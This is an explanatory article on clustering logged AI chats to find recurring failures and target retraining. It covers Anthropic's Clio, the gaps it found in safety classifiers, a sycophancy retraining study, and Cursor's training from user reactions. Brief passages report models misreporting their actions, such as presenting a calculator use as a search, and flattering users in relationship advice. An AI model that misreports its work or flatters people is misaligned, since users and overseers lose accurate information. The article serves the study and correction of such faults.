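# Mining deployment logs for failure clusters to target model retraining

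## How a logged conversation becomes training data

Mining deployment logs for failure clusters is a way to improve an AI model after its release. A developer searches records of real use for recurring mistakes, groups similar ones, and trains the next version of the model on examples that target them. The method applies mainly to large language models, which power coding assistants and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. A shorter stage called post-training then shapes how they answer and act, and developers can use it to try to correct particular faults.

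Developers also test models before release, but benchmarks and staged attacks "can only test for issues we think to look for", as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) write in *Clio*, their paper on Anthropic's system for summarising its users' chats. Logs contain requests that testers didn't anticipate. They also contain far too many conversations for people to read, so almost every step described below relies on one model processing the output of another.

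### What a log contains and what counts as a failure

A deployment log is the stored record of real users' conversations with a released model, or of agent sessions, in which the model works through a task using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It consists mainly of the messages on both sides. The transcripts that Tamkin and colleagues process can also include function calls (the model's requests to a tool), system prompts, images and metadata. Account data shows which chats come from the same person. Some logs also record how the user reacted. The AI code editor Cursor has a model named Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and shows a suggestion when it is confident enough. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training it on which suggestions people accept and reject. Chatbots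 collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong".

A conversation can go wrong in several ways. The model may give a wrong answer, refuse a harmless request, or give an unsafe answer that the developer's rules forbid. It may also tell the user that it did something it did not do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an example called "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator but presented the action as a search, and a user would have had little chance of noticing.

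Retraining does not fix everything that looks like a failure in a log. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system from Fastino Labs that runs the whole cycle from logs to retrained model. The system labels each group of failures as either fixable or external, with "external" covering badly designed prompts, mismatched data formats and ambiguous questions. The paper is one of the few published accounts of the complete cycle, though it concerns small models and synthetic logs.

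### The loop, with one invented failure

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot counts forward from a date as if every month had 30 days. A user asks which day falls 90 days after 15 July. The chatbot answers 15 October, but the correct answer is 13 October.

The developer draws 200,000 chats at random from the past month, and 240 of them contain this error, though nobody knows it yet. How the developer draws the sample affects every later count. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sample whole conversations and sometimes sample individual model outputs, keeping one per conversation. Output sampling gives long conversations more weight, so a fault that tends to appear late in long sessions will look more common. In this invented example, each chat contains a single response, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

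The next step is to extract facets from each chat, which are attributes such as its topic, its language or the task requested. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For the rest, Tamkin and colleagues had a small, cheap model answer a fixed question about the chat in at most two sentences, without names or other proper nouns. They estimated that processing 100,000 chats would cost $48.81, including $45 for extraction. At their 2024 prices, the invented sample would cost about $98.

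The wording of that question determines what the conversations in each group have in common. If the developer asks only what task the user wanted, good and bad answers on the same subject end up together. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) describes Forge, a system instructed to group failures by the mechanism behind them rather than by topic or surface wording, so that a model could later write new examples from the group's description alone. Date errors occur in leases, visa applications and prescriptions, which grouping by topic would separate. So the developer in the example asks both what the user wanted and whether the answer was sound.

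To group text by meaning, software first converts each piece into an **embedding**, a list of numbers that works like map coordinates. A map needs only two numbers to locate a town, but Tamkin and colleagues use 768 for each summary. The model that produces the list has learned to put sentences with similar meanings at nearby points. "Find the date 90 days after signing" and "Work out when a 60-day notice period ends" share few words but are close together, while a request for a soup recipe is far from both.

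**Clustering.** K-means divides those points into k groups, where the developer chooses k. It places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, and then moves each centre to the average position of its points. It repeats the last two steps until no point changes group.

Four points on a line, at 1, 2, 9 and 11, show how k-means works. Suppose the two centres start at 1 and 2. The centre at 1 gets only the point at 1, and the other centre gets 2, 9 and 11, whose average is about 7.3. The point at 2 is now closer to 1 than to 7.3, so it switches. The centres move to 1.5 and 10, and after that nothing changes. No pass increases the total squared distance between the points and their centres, which k-means is designed to minimise. It does not always find the smallest possible total, and different starting centres can produce different groups.

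K-means also puts every chat in some group, however poorly it fits. Tamkin and colleagues found no clear gaps between conversation types, so the choice of k strongly affects where the borders fall. They withhold their own values of k because these could help someone work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper on the same task, sets k to give an average of about 150 conversations per cluster, which would mean roughly 1,300 clusters for the invented sample.

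A model next writes a title for each cluster from a selection of its summaries. In Clio, nobody may see a cluster until it meets an aggregation threshold, a minimum number of conversations and accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of Clio's privacy, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster that is too small. In the invented run, a cluster of 210 chats titled "Calculate deadlines and end dates" contains 180 of the 240 errors. That makes it a failure cluster, a group of logged conversations where the model makes similar mistakes.

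The other 60 errors are in other clusters because the date was one line in a longer request, such as one for a letter to a landlord, and the summary left it out. This kind of omission is realistic. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand, the main fault they found was that summaries of long chats on several topics sometimes dropped some of the user's requests.

**Confirmation.** A cluster could still be an accident of sampling, so Atreja and colleagues' system writes new inputs meant to trigger the suspected fault and runs the released model on them. In *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance*, an account of retraining at a company, Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) used a strict test, counting a task as a failure only if the model failed it on all three attempts in each of three separate runs. Their failures came from a programming benchmark, not from users'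 chats. In the example, the developer writes 100 new date questions and the chatbot gets 78 wrong.

The cluster shows that the fault exists, but it missed a quarter of the cases, so it gives a poor estimate of how common the fault is. To measure that, the developer needs a classifier, an automated test that labels whether a conversation shows a given failure. A classifier that is a language model with a written rubric is called a grader. In the invented example, the grader checks all 200,000 chats and flags all 240 cases, a prevalence of 120 per 100,000 responses. By comparison, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) measured calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 at 35.2 per 100,000.

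The invented grader makes no mistakes, but real classifiers do. Anthropic's short post on its *Clio* system (2024) mentions safety classifiers that sometimes flagged job seekers asking for advice on their own résumés and sometimes missed harmful content when the user had asked for a translation.

The developer can correct the logged chats and train on them, or write new examples from the description of the fault. Examples that a model writes are called synthetic data. Atreja and colleagues' system typically uses 500 to 3,000 examples for text-generation tasks. Correct answers to the failing type of question make up 40–60% of them. "Hard negatives", which look like the failing questions but have a different right answer, make up 25–35%. The remaining 10–20% comes from the model's earlier training data, to preserve what the model already does well.

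In this invented example, the developer writes 500 new date questions with correct answers and 300 hard negatives, and adds 200 older examples. One hard negative asks for the date three months after 15 July, which is 15 October. Without examples like that, the chatbot might learn to count days even when the user said months.

It is uncertain whether a thousand examples would be enough for a large chatbot. Rajbahadur and colleagues used 9,697 to improve a mid-sized model's programming. In the process, they kept only 4,064 of 41,280 model-generated problems after removing duplicates and checking quality.

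OpenAI describes two stages of post-training in its updates to the models in ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system gives each a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Examples that target a fault can be used in either stage.

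**Testing and release.** Fixing one failure can cause others, so the retrained model has to pass tests before release. Atreja and colleagues allow it to fail at most two of the held-out cases that the old model got right. Rajbahadur and colleagues required better scores on two programming benchmarks and let mathematics scores fall by no more than one point. The hypothetical developer also reruns the 240 bad chats with the new model, which gets 24 of them wrong. Scores on other tasks hold steady, so the developer releases the model.

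A month later, the developer draws a fresh sample of 200,000 chats and runs the same grader with the same rubric. It flags 30 errors, or 15 per 100,000, down from 120 per 100,000. The drop is too large to be chance, since a true average of 30 would produce a count between about 20 and 41 in most months. A sample of 10,000 chats would have been much less useful, because the developer would expect only about 12 errors before the fix and one or two after it.

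Even with the large sample, the fall might have little to do with the training. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than between models, although changes to the system prompt complicated that comparison. Users may also have asked fewer date questions, so the developer counts those too. The first sample had 300, with 240 answered wrongly, and the second had 290, with 30 answered wrongly. The error rate fell from 80% to about 10%, so this fix did work.

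### Three uses that people often confuse

The loop uses logs in more than one way, and a permission that covers one use may not cover another.

Studying logs in aggregate means reading cluster titles and counts. This does not change the released model, and most staff never see a chat. When Tamkin and colleagues published their paper in 2024, Anthropic was analysing a million Claude.ai conversations this way while its policy was not to train its generative models on user conversations by default.

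Testing on logs means having a candidate model answer real past requests and grading its answers. OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation. The output is a set of rates, but computing them requires running whole conversations through the new model. OpenAI used about 1.3 million de-identified chats, from which software had removed names, account links and similar identifiers. Removing these does not make a chat anonymous, because what people write about their lives can still identify them. OpenAI took chats only from users who allow it to use their data to improve models.

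Training on logs changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, based on what users wrote or did, so one user's messages can in principle affect what another user sees.

The date example involved studying the cluster and testing through the 240 reruns, but its training examples were new questions and older training data, with no messages from the sampled chats. A developer could therefore run the whole loop and still truthfully promise not to train on its users' chats.

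### Three views of how to do it

Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic argue that models should summarise chats automatically, with several layers of safeguards, so that analysts can find patterns nobody predicted without reading the conversations. They accept that free-text summaries are hard to reconcile with a formal privacy guarantee, and they rely on tests of the safeguards instead.

Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent into training rewards. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues justify this approach by arguing that simulated users never perfectly match real ones.

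Liu and colleagues at Google want provable privacy, so their system uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the published result. They object to Clio because a safeguard that depends on a model obeying a prompt may not work with the next model. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of how people use Google's image tools, presents their method as part of its privacy toolkit.

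These camps differ on detection, privacy, speed and consent. A summary can miss a fault buried in a long chat, but a user's reaction misses any fault the user fails to notice, and someone who copies the wrong date, 15 October, into a calendar may well look satisfied. Thresholds and added noise hide small clusters, and new faults usually start as small clusters. On privacy, the camps disagree about whether good test results are enough or a proof is needed. On speed, Cursor can ship a new version of its agent every five hours, whereas OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch the previous May, according to its post on ChatGPT. Consent matters most for direct training, which needs chats from people who have agreed to it, and those people may not use the model as everyone else does.

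## The case for automated summaries of chats: Anthropic's Clio

Claude's users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. Tamkin and colleagues argue that people shouldn't be reading them anyway, because users share sensitive personal and business information in these chats, and reviewers would find the work repetitive and sometimes distressing. Developers also have a commercial reason not to publish what they learn, since usage data would reveal their customers to competitors. The public therefore knew very little about how people used AI models when the paper came out in December 2024.

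Tamkin and colleagues propose having a model read the chats and showing people only descriptions of groups of chats. Their system, Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", does for chats roughly what Google Trends does for web searches. Because it works from real usage, analysts may also find problems that no pre-release test covered. They present Clio as a complement to such tests, because a problem found in use can become a test for the next model.

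Clio's developers also defend building the tool. Clustering software was already common, and other groups had recently published similar systems for ordinary text, so withholding Clio would not have kept the technique from anyone. They saw the main question as whether it is right to apply the technique to people's chats, and they argue that it is, given the privacy protections and the public benefit of knowing how people use AI. They accept that some users may still find the tool invasive, and they give this as a reason for describing it openly.

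### From a chat to a map

A Clio run starts with a sample of chats, usually drawn at random from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Analysts can narrow the sample first by having a small model answer a yes-or-no question about every chat. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, Anthropic kept only chats that related in some way to US politics or voting.

Clio then extracts the facets. Tamkin and colleagues used four that need a model: the user's overall request, the task the model has to perform, the language of the chat, and a concern score from 1 to 5 for how worrying the chat looks for safety. The software clusters the chats on one facet, such as the task, and uses the others to describe the resulting clusters. An analyst can colour each cluster by language, average concern score or the share of chats in which Claude refused, and can see how those shares change over time. A failure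 can therefore show up as a high concern score or refusal rate in a cluster about an ordinary subject, even if it doesn't form its own cluster.

One of the paper's examples comes from WildChat, a public dataset of chats with OpenAI's models. A player of the online game Jailbreak asks why his crew would want to play ranked matches while the top crews are online, and tells the model not to give generic answers about improving skills. In Clio's summary, the user wants reasons to play such matches "beyond just generic skill improvement". Clio puts the chat in a cluster called "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings". The cluster one level up is "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies", and the top-level cluster is "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment".

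The summary records what the player asked for but doesn't show whether the answer was any good, because Clio's question covered only the request. That is a gap for someone looking for failures. The prompt does allow summaries to cover more than the request, since it includes a sample summary about a broken dishwasher which notes that it took several attempts to get the right answer.

To title a cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The outside summaries provide contrast, which pushes the model towards names such as "Assist with high school math homework" rather than "Help with homework".

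A large run produces thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in levels. It first sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40, because the full list might be too long for Claude to process at once. Claude proposes broader headings for each neighbourhood, merges headings that overlap, assigns every cluster to the best heading and then renames the headings to fit their contents. The target number of clusters at each level is (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)) times the number at the level below, where n_base is the number of clusters at the bottom, n_top the number at the top and L the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the target for the middle level is 100. Claude can depart from the target by up to half either way.

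Analysts can explore the clusters as a tree or a map. To draw the map, an algorithm called UMAP reduces the 768 numbers for each chat to two while trying to keep neighbouring chats close together. The map doesn't affect which cluster each chat belongs to. It helps analysts browse, which matters because they may not know what to search for.

### Four privacy layers

Clio applies four privacy safeguards before analysts see its results. The model that summarises each chat is told to leave out private information. A cluster is shown only if it includes enough different accounts as well as enough conversations, so one person who asks the same thing 500 times does not create a visible cluster. The model that titles the clusters is also told to omit private details. Another model then reads every title and description and removes any cluster that is still too specific.

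Ordinary code can enforce only the size threshold. The other three layers depend on a model following its prompt, which it does not always do. When summarizing chats, the model is instructed to leave out proper nouns, yet its summary of the gaming chat includes the name Jailbreak, and another published example includes Minecraft. Neither name identifies anybody, but these lapses show why Tamkin and colleagues did not want to rely on a single layer.

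Anthropic measured the combined effect of Clio's privacy steps on a five-point scale. A score of 1 means the text could identify an individual, and 2 means it could identify a particular organisation or community. A score of 3, which Anthropic considers acceptable, means the text might narrow things down to a few thousand people. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw chats scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% after the summary step. Nearly all of the cluster descriptions, which are what analysts see, scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

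This is good evidence that the layers remove most private detail, but weaker evidence that they remove all of it. If each cluster held 100 chats, as Tamkin and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, 5,000 chats would make about 50 clusters. Finding no bad cluster among 50 is compatible with a true rate of bad clusters as high as about 6%. The model that did the scoring was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but people and models had made the unsafe examples by inserting fictional private details into clean descriptions, and real leaks may be harder to spot. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the layers could fail together on the same chat, and they warn that a cluster might reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any one member.

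Clio's privacy safeguards offer no formal guarantee because free text is difficult to fit to differential privacy or to an older standard called k-anonymity. Differential privacy can protect a published count of users because one person changes the count by at most one, and a known amount of random noise can hide that change. Removing one chat, however, might leave a cluster title unchanged or change every word of it. K-anonymity requires each published record to match at least k − 1 others on the details that could identify someone, which suits a table with fixed columns but not free text. The outside study *CLIOPATRA* later attacked Clio's safeguards.

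### How well the clusters match the chats

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage of Clio by hand, then checked the system as a whole. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. They also reviewed 5,904 assignments of chats to clusters and found that about 3% of the chats in an average cluster did not clearly belong there. The mistakes were often subtle, such as placing a request to analyse a stock among business case studies.

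Anthropic tested the whole system on 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics were already known. Researchers listed 20 broad categories, and Claude invented narrower topics within each and wrote chats on them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without seeing the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy ranged from about 93% in Georgian to 95% in English.

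The 94% figure is a fair measure of whether Clio keeps different topics apart, but the test was easier than real use for two reasons. First, Claude wrote each test chat around one topic, so every chat had a right answer. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, and Clio assigns each chat to a single cluster. Second, Clio had the correct list of categories for the final step. When Tamkin and colleagues let it invent its own categories, most were sensible, but it placed many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

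Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. The Clio paper attributes part of the fall to Claude's reluctance to deal with these subjects, both when it wrote the test chats and when it analysed them. Some of the harmful categories also overlapped. A safety team would be working with this kind of material, so 84% is probably the better guide to the accuracy it could expect.

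Neither figure shows how well Clio groups chats by what the model did wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which accompanied a pilot for outside researchers, says the accuracy figures in the original paper came from facets that describe a conversation's topic. Anthropic had not validated facets that ask Claude to judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and it warns readers not to cite the published figures in support of them. Mining for failures depends mostly on facets that judge behaviour.

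Clio has a stronger case on cost. Processing 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81, of which $3.75 goes to titling the clusters, six cents to building the hierarchy, and the rest to reading and summarising the chats. A person who spent one minute on each chat would need about 1,700 hours. The cost estimate assumes chats of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and one written summary for each, so extra facets would raise the cost. Agent sessions can be much longer. At the same prices, a session of 100,000 tokens would cost about 2.5 cents just to read, some 50 times as much as an average chat.

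### Finding weak spots in classifiers

In the 2024 paper, Clio's clearest contribution to finding failures is in checking the classifiers Anthropic uses to catch users who break its rules. Nobody can find the classifiers' mistakes by reading millions of chats, and their output doesn't show which violations they missed.

Tamkin and colleagues looked for places where two imperfect detectors disagree. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a concern score to each of 500,000 Claude.ai chats, randomly sampled from the two weeks ending 13 November 2024. For every cluster, they compared the average concern score with the share of chats that the existing classifiers had flagged. Across clusters, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other, and they still disagree on many clusters.

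Some clusters had many flags but low concern scores. The résumé requests mentioned earlier were among them, perhaps because résumés contain personal details like those in attempts to track someone. The classifiers also flagged programming questions that touched on security or networking, chats about choosing a profile picture, and combat statistics for the game Dungeons & Dragons, where a list of weapons and damage can look like a plan for violence.

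Other clusters had high concern scores but relatively few flags. They included the translation requests mentioned earlier, where the classifiers missed sexually explicit text. The classifiers flagged 60% of the chats in a cluster of requests for uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes".

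The classifiers did not necessarily miss the other 69%, because some chats in the cluster may have broken no rule, and the title may describe the worst of them better than the typical one. The comparison also treats the concern score as correct, although it is one model's opinion. In the 200 chats that people reviewed, Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, which is strong but leaves room for error. A large gap between the two measures is a good reason to inspect a cluster and find out which measure was wrong.

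Claude didn't necessarily do anything harmful in an unflagged chat. It may have refused the request, and Anthropic runs other safeguards. The method finds faults in the system that monitors the chats, which a developer can fix by changing a classifier without retraining Claude. It could also find Claude's own mistakes if a grader scored the answers and the developer compared those scores with, say, thumbs-down ratings for each cluster. The paper does not report such a test.

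### Safety runs

The privacy protections described so far apply to Clio as a research tool. Anthropic also uses Clio to find people who break its rules. Those runs drop two of the four safeguards, the size thresholds and the final check of cluster descriptions, and their results can be traced to individual accounts. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a page in Anthropic's privacy centre, calls this "a different version of Clio" and says that access is limited to a small number of authorised staff.

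Tamkin and colleagues dropped the thresholds because a few accounts can do a lot of damage, and a minimum number of accounts would hide them. In one case, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude. In another, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single chat broke the rules, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic removed. A third cluster contained sexual roleplay from many accounts using the same complicated prompt. According to the paper, simple text matching would have missed several of these attempts because the wording varied even though the meaning stayed the same.

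When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team may read the flagged conversations in a secure environment. The team does not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster. The safety runs also cover some traffic from developers who use Claude through its API, which the published research results leave out. These runs exclude some accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose data Anthropic has agreed not to retain.

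After launching Claude's ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic also ran Clio on chats that used it. The company had tested the feature beforehand but assumed that it could not have foreseen every risk, and it used the results to refine its safeguards and act against accounts. Of the uses described in the paper, this is the closest to the search for unforeseen problems promised in its opening argument, but the paper gives few details of what Clio found.

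The two versions of Clio show a trade-off. Dropping the thresholds in research runs would reveal more of the model's new and rare faults, but it would also remove the protections that make the research version easier to defend. The paper's examples of dropping them mainly concern abuse by users, and it does not argue for dropping them to find Claude's errors.

### The stated limits

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge problems that can arise at each stage. The model that writes summaries may invent details or miss sarcasm. K-means handles unusual topics badly, and a mixed cluster may get a title too broad to show what it contains. Clio has access only to what people type, so it cannot determine what they intend or what they do afterwards. The privacy rules remove some useful clusters, including some about public figures and organisations. Results from Claude may not hold for another company's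 model, because its users may differ.

Two of Clio's stated limits matter most for finding failures. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It also cannot prove that a fault is absent. If no cluster description mentions a fault, the fault may be rare, missing from the summaries, or spread thinly over many clusters. Tamkin and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as leads to check before basing decisions on them.

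After almost two years of use, Anthropic added more warnings about Clio in its guidance for outside researchers. Cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the prompt tells Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly and to prefer titles that do so, and partly because Claude tends to find some problem when asked to look for one. For example, Claude may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence". Anthropic accepts this bias because it reveals real harms, though it also produces false alarms.

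The bias gets worse when Claude has no option to answer that there is nothing to report. If a developer uses a facet to ask what the assistant did wrong, Claude will name a failure even in chats that had none, and the clusters will make failures look more common than they are. Anthropic recommends adding an option such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to pick out the problem chats before clustering them. The second approach requires the developer to know in advance which failure to look for, so it gives up some of Clio's ability to find unexpected ones.

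Anthropic also advises against using cluster sizes as measurements. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, because Claude may describe the same behaviour in different words, which splits it between groups. In the date example from the previous section, a cluster of 210 chats in one month might become two clusters of about 100 in the next, even if the chatbot got dates wrong just as often. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories for counting, and clusters for understanding what each category contains.

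Privacy makes these errors harder to catch. In its post on the pilot, Anthropic notes that a badly worded question can put chats in categories that misrepresent them, and that nobody can read the chats to check. Its own staff deal with this by rewriting their questions over several weeks. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. A developer that uses research runs to choose targets for retraining has the same problem, and would want to confirm each fault on new test questions or on chats that users have agreed to share.

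### What Anthropic has done with the findings

In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues described using Clio to learn how people use Claude and to strengthen Anthropic's safeguards. They mentioned product improvement only in general terms, and none of their examples involved retraining Claude to correct a fault that Clio had found. Those examples predate Anthropic's 2025 change to its consumer terms.

Anthropic kept using the tool, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. *Societal Impacts*, the web page of the Anthropic team responsible for much of this work, lists a study of how much autonomy people give AI agents and whether the agents' actions are risky, based on millions of interactions. The team also commits there to turning its findings into changes in Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and better products. According to an outside index of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview,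 a model from early 2026, clusters of real use informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of which tasks the model prefers. This would be an example of Clio's results being used to build an evaluation.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) has the clearest link to training. The researchers sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April and kept one per user, leaving about 639,000. A classifier picked out the roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another checked for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, based on whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

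The study found sycophancy in 9% of these chats overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that subject had the most sycophantic chats in total. The published shares imply that about 1,100 of some 4,500 relationship chats were sycophantic, which is a third of all the sycophantic chats in the study. In a typical case, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

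The researchers then looked at what triggered the sycophancy. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship chats, compared with an average of 15% in the other areas. The rate of sycophancy was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Some users criticised Claude's first assessment, and others gave a lot of detail from their own side. The researchers wrote synthetic relationship scenarios based on these patterns. During training, the new model gave two answers to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Anthropic used this data to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

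Anthropic has said publicly that findings from Clio shape the training of its models as well as its safeguards and research. In this account, the researchers used a description of how conversations go wrong to write new conversations for the training data.

However, the example supports a narrower claim than the one Tamkin and colleagues began with. Sycophancy was a well-known fault that Anthropic was already measuring, and the nine subject areas came largely from earlier research on how people seek guidance. The tool showed where a familiar problem was worst and what provoked it, which is useful for choosing training data, but it didn't uncover a failure that nobody had thought to look for. A published case in which it did, and in which the finding was used to retrain a model, would be much stronger evidence for searching without a list.

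To test the training, Anthropic collected real guidance chats that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new models part of each chat as if they had written the earlier replies themselves. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate was half that of Opus 4.6, and both new models also improved in other areas. Because the chats were chosen to be difficult, the result does not show how far the 25% rate in ordinary use has fallen.

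Anthropic does not say how much of the improvement came from the new data, because many things change between one model and the next and it had no comparison model. Training a second copy of Opus 4.7 without the relationship scenarios and giving it the same test would have largely answered that question.

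## The case for training directly on how people use the model

Anthropic took several steps to get from users' chats about relationships to new training data. Some developers skip most of these steps by treating each user's reaction as a score for what the model just did and training the model to earn higher scores.

Supporters of direct training point out that users know what they wanted and show it by keeping an answer, correcting it or asking again, whereas an outside grader has to infer it from the transcript. They see clustering as an indirect route that loses information at each step, from the short summary to the analyst's description of the fault. If programmers keep deleting a certain kind of edit, direct training makes that kind of edit rarer, even if nobody at the company has noticed the pattern. It can also reduce faults too scattered to form a cluster, as long as users notice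 them.

Besides the difficulty of simulating real users, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor cite the scale of use in their account of training the Composer agent. They describe 10- to 100-fold growth, which produces trillions of tokens that could provide a training signal.

### How a reaction becomes a training signal

Some user reactions are explicit, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings convert easily into positive or negative rewards, and a training method called KTO can use them directly because it needs only single answers marked good or bad. Other methods need preference pairs, which are two answers to the same request with one marked as better. A chatbot company can collect them by showing users two answers side by side and asking them to choose.

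Other reactions are implicit. A code editor records whether the programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion, and it can check later whether an agent's edit is still in the project. In a chat, the reaction is usually in the user's next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts complaints into four categories: the user rephrases the request, points out an error without correcting it, points out an error and explains the correction, or asks for something the answer left out. A classifier can find these messages, and the developer can then give the preceding answer a low reward. Alternatively, a model can rewrite the answer to address the complaint, and the rewrite and the original form a preference pair.

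Many user messages give no feedback on the model's previous answer. If someone asks for an email to a teammate and then asks for 27 times 4, the second request is not evidence of whether the email was good. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that learns from follow-up messages and produces a training signal close to zero when the follow-up is unrelated to the answer.

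Abandoned sessions are harder to use. A person may close the window because the answer was useless or because it was all they needed, so giving every abandoned session a low reward would penalise some of the best answers. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) notes that researchers have also used the length of users' replies to estimate satisfaction. This measure has a similar weakness, since people write long messages both when they are interested and when they are annoyed.

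### One rejected edit, worked through

Suppose a programmer renames a variable, and Cursor's Tab model suggests a change to the next line. She ignores it and keeps typing, so the editor records a rejection.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate Tab's reward with three values: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance that a user accepts is a, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75a − 0.25(1 − a), which simplifies to a − 0.25. Showing it is therefore better than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor can change this threshold by choosing different rewards.

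The training method, called a policy gradient, changes each weight in proportion to the reward multiplied by the gradient of log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action it took. The gradient measures how quickly log p rises as that weight rises. A positive reward therefore makes the action more likely, and a negative reward makes it less likely.

For example, a model with a single weight w might show the suggestion with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If w is 0.405, p is 60% and the gradient of log p is 1 − p, or 0.4. Multiplying this by the rejection's reward of −0.25 gives −0.1, so with a step size of 1 the weight falls to 0.305 and p drops to about 58%. If she had accepted the suggestion, the weight would have risen by 0.3 and p would have reached about 67%. Three rejections in a batch cancel one acceptance, which matches the 25% target acceptance rate.

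A real model has a huge number of weights, and the same calculation adjusts each one slightly, averaging over a large batch of reactions. Because the model uses the same weights in other situations, the update also changes what it suggests to other programmers with similar code. The calculation does not record why the programmer rejected the edit. The edit may have been wrong, or she may have been typing too fast to read it.

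The formula is valid only if the model being trained produced the suggestions, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. In September 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and gather the data for the next step. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other companies train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' judgements and release a new model every few months.

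### What Cursor reports

Cursor wanted Tab to interrupt programmers less often. It could have added a separate filter like the one Parth Thakkar found in 2022 in GitHub Copilot, a competing coding assistant. That filter was a small statistical model with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing when the filter's score was below 15%. Cursor instead changed Tab itself, so that the decision about whether to show a suggestion could draw on what the model had already learned about code.

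The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. Cursor does not give the old acceptance rate, but if it was 30%, users who previously saw 100 suggestions and accepted 30 would now see 79 and still accept about 30, with about 21 fewer unwanted suggestions.

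That is a real benefit, but the reward was designed to raise the acceptance rate, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked as intended. It is weaker evidence that the accepted code was any better. GitHub had this problem with Copilot, which it originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate. *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub began to optimise for the characters that users accept and then keep, among other measures, and reports a 20% increase in those characters. Cursor's full reward for Tab accounts for the size of a suggestion, which should reduce the same risk.

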